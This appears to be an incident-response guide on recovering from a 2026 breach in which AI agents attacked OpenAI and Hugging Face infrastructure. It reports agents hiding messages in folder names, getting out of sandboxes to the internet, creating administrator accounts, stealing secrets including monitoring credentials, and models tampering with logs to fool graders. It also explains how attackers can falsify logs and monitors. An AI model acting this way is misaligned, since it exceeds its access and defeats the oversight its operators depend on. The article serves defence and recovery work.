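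### What remains after the sandbox is gone

Deleting a sandbox removes the running code and its temporary files, but some of what the agent left outside the sandbox will reach its replacement.

Many agents keep notes between sessions, and these need to be reassessed too. If an attacker wrote "the security team has approved direct pushes" into those notes, a clean agent with a new token will still read it. The company can discard the notes or restore a copy from before the attacker could have changed them. Asking the agent to check its own notes is a poor substitute because it would have to read the planted text.

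When OpenAI first rebuilt the package service, it wiped the agents' message board, but the agents soon made another and hid messages in folder names. OpenAI had trained the model behind those agents while the first board existed, and it thinks training probably made the idea more obvious by reinforcing similar behaviour. A company that trains models on its agents' past sessions should therefore leave out sessions from the period when its systems may have been compromised.

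A snapshot of a running sandbox can contain an altered program and working credentials, so restoring it may also restore the breach. Attackers also make their own copies. On 19 July, an agent at OpenAI mounted a cloned disk from one of the company's nodes. Wiping a node doesn't erase clones of its disk, so the company has to search the cloud account for copies and delete them once investigators have what they need.

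The standby pool of pre-started sandboxes may hold pods made from an altered template, so the company should restore the template first and then empty the pool. It should also clear image caches. In July, agents got OpenAI's package service to store their own image under a trusted image's name. A new container that requested the trusted image could have started the agents' version, but OpenAI found no evidence that any did.

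Tickets, scheduled jobs and half-finished tasks are stored outside the pod, so an attacker may have added some or changed their text. The example company should hold the queue, check that a known person wrote each original ticket, and then recreate the task from that ticket.

The coding agent's changes are already on the code host, and some may be in production. The company has to review every change from the breach period again, including merged ones, and rebuild any software made from them. If the agent posted comments or called other services, someone has to contact the recipients. The company can't take back source code that an attacker has copied.

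Hugging Face's *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* describes an attacking agent that worked from short-lived sandboxes. Each sandbox started from scratch, but the agent rebuilt its tools, recovered its channels and carried on.

### Which logs to believe

A record is useful after a breach if the attacker could neither alter it nor control what went into it, but few logs meet both conditions.

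After a node breach, the code host, the model provider and the cloud's token service still have reliable records of the requests they received. The cluster's audit log is also reliable, but it omits commands sent directly to the kubelet. After a cloud breach, logs inside the account are suspect because an administrator can usually delete them or stop their collection. After an identity breach, most logs may be intact but attribute the attacker's actions to real employees. If the attacker has the signing key, investigators can look for logins at the code host that have no matching entry at the identity provider.

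*Append-only* storage accepts new entries and prevents anyone from changing or deleting old ones until a set date. It protects entries that arrived before the attacker did, but an attacker on the node can still send false entries or none at all. The company should therefore set an alert for any source that stops sending entries.

If the cloud administrator also runs the log store, an attacker with that administrator's login may be able to shorten the retention period or send new logs elsewhere. The example company's log account has its own administrators with separate logins, so the logs remain useful after both a cloud breach and an identity breach.

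Monitoring tools need the same separation. On 19 July, agents read 956 secrets from OpenAI's secrets manager, including credentials for the sensors of the security tool that had raised the alarm. An attacker with such credentials might be able to interfere with a sensor or send false data in its name, so they should be replaced. OpenAI also says its models sometimes tried to erase or tamper with their own message logs to fool automated graders. None of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors received.

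Hugging Face was lucky to recover some of the agent's own logs. According to the timeline quoted by Schneier on Security, responders found them in the outside sandbox the agent had used as a base and matched them against the platform's records. The commercial AI models they first tried for the analysis refused, because the providers' safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, which it could run on its own machines, so the stolen credentials in the logs also stayed inside the company. It advises others to test such a model and have it ready before a breach.

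Responders can misread an attack even when the logs are complete. Rob T. Lee, writing for the security training organisation SANS, says that the agents' monologues and scattered benchmark code contaminated the evidence. Responders could not tell some of that code from real rootkits, programs that hide an intruder's presence. Lee concludes that rebuilding from known-good images is better than trying to reconstruct an attack path that the attacker may have partly hallucinated.

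### What Hugging Face and OpenAI did

| Area | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Way in | Closed two faults in its dataset processing | Blocked the known routes to administrator rights, then removed the package service from the research environment |
| Machines | Removed the attacker's footholds and rebuilt the compromised nodes | Reimaged the compromised nodes and began rebuilding the whole cluster, its database and its storage |
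| Credentials and accounts | Replaced the affected credentials, then began replacing others as a precaution | Removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created |
| What may run | Stricter admission controls | A microVM for every workload in that environment |
| Network | No change listed in its disclosure | Cut outbound access, deleted private links to its web cache and blocked the creation of internet-facing load balancers |
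| Detection | Serious alerts reach a responder within minutes, on any day of the week | Monitoring of models' reasoning; responders should pause the activity if they cannot rule out a real problem within 30 minutes |

Hugging Face rebuilt roughly a third of its infrastructure, according to Lee, which suggests that the rebuild went well beyond the nodes known to be compromised. OpenAI shut down the research model behind most of the attack and moved its weights to restricted storage. For the longer term, OpenAI is adding network limits at both the sandbox and the cluster, with controls to stop a compromised service from changing its own limits. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) also lists clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

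The clearest result so far is a rebuild that failed to keep agents off the internet. OpenAI brought its rebuilt package service online early on 6 July, after removing the shared credential and blocking the known flaw. The first three recorded attempts to get out through it failed, but agents reached the internet again just after midnight on 8 July, less than 47 hours after the rebuild. Replacing the software and its credentials had not changed what the service was allowed to reach. It could still connect to the internet, and agents found another way to use that connection.

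Some evidence suggests that Hugging Face's credential replacement worked. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials that OpenAI later found among its own agents' files. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) lists mass credential replacement among the measures "that worked", along with immutable infrastructure (machines that a company replaces instead of repairing). It was published on 27 July, two weeks after the last recovered action, which is early to judge a recovery. Lee, who co-wrote it, tells readers to discount his enthusiasm.

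OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The claim comes from a test on past data, and OpenAI says it used hindsight from the investigation to improve how well the monitor recognises this kind of behaviour, so the monitor may do worse on an attack it has not seen. The outside review does not resolve this question either. METR says OpenAI chose the dates the review covered, 26 June to 13 July, and Redwood Research lists the planned fixes as out of scope.

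The example company can get better evidence about its recovery with little effort. Before restarting the coding agent, it can present each old token and key to every service that used to accept it and confirm that the service refuses. It can then repeat the forbidden connections from inside the new pod. It should keep monitoring for the old credentials, because a later attempt to use one would show that the attacker is still trying.
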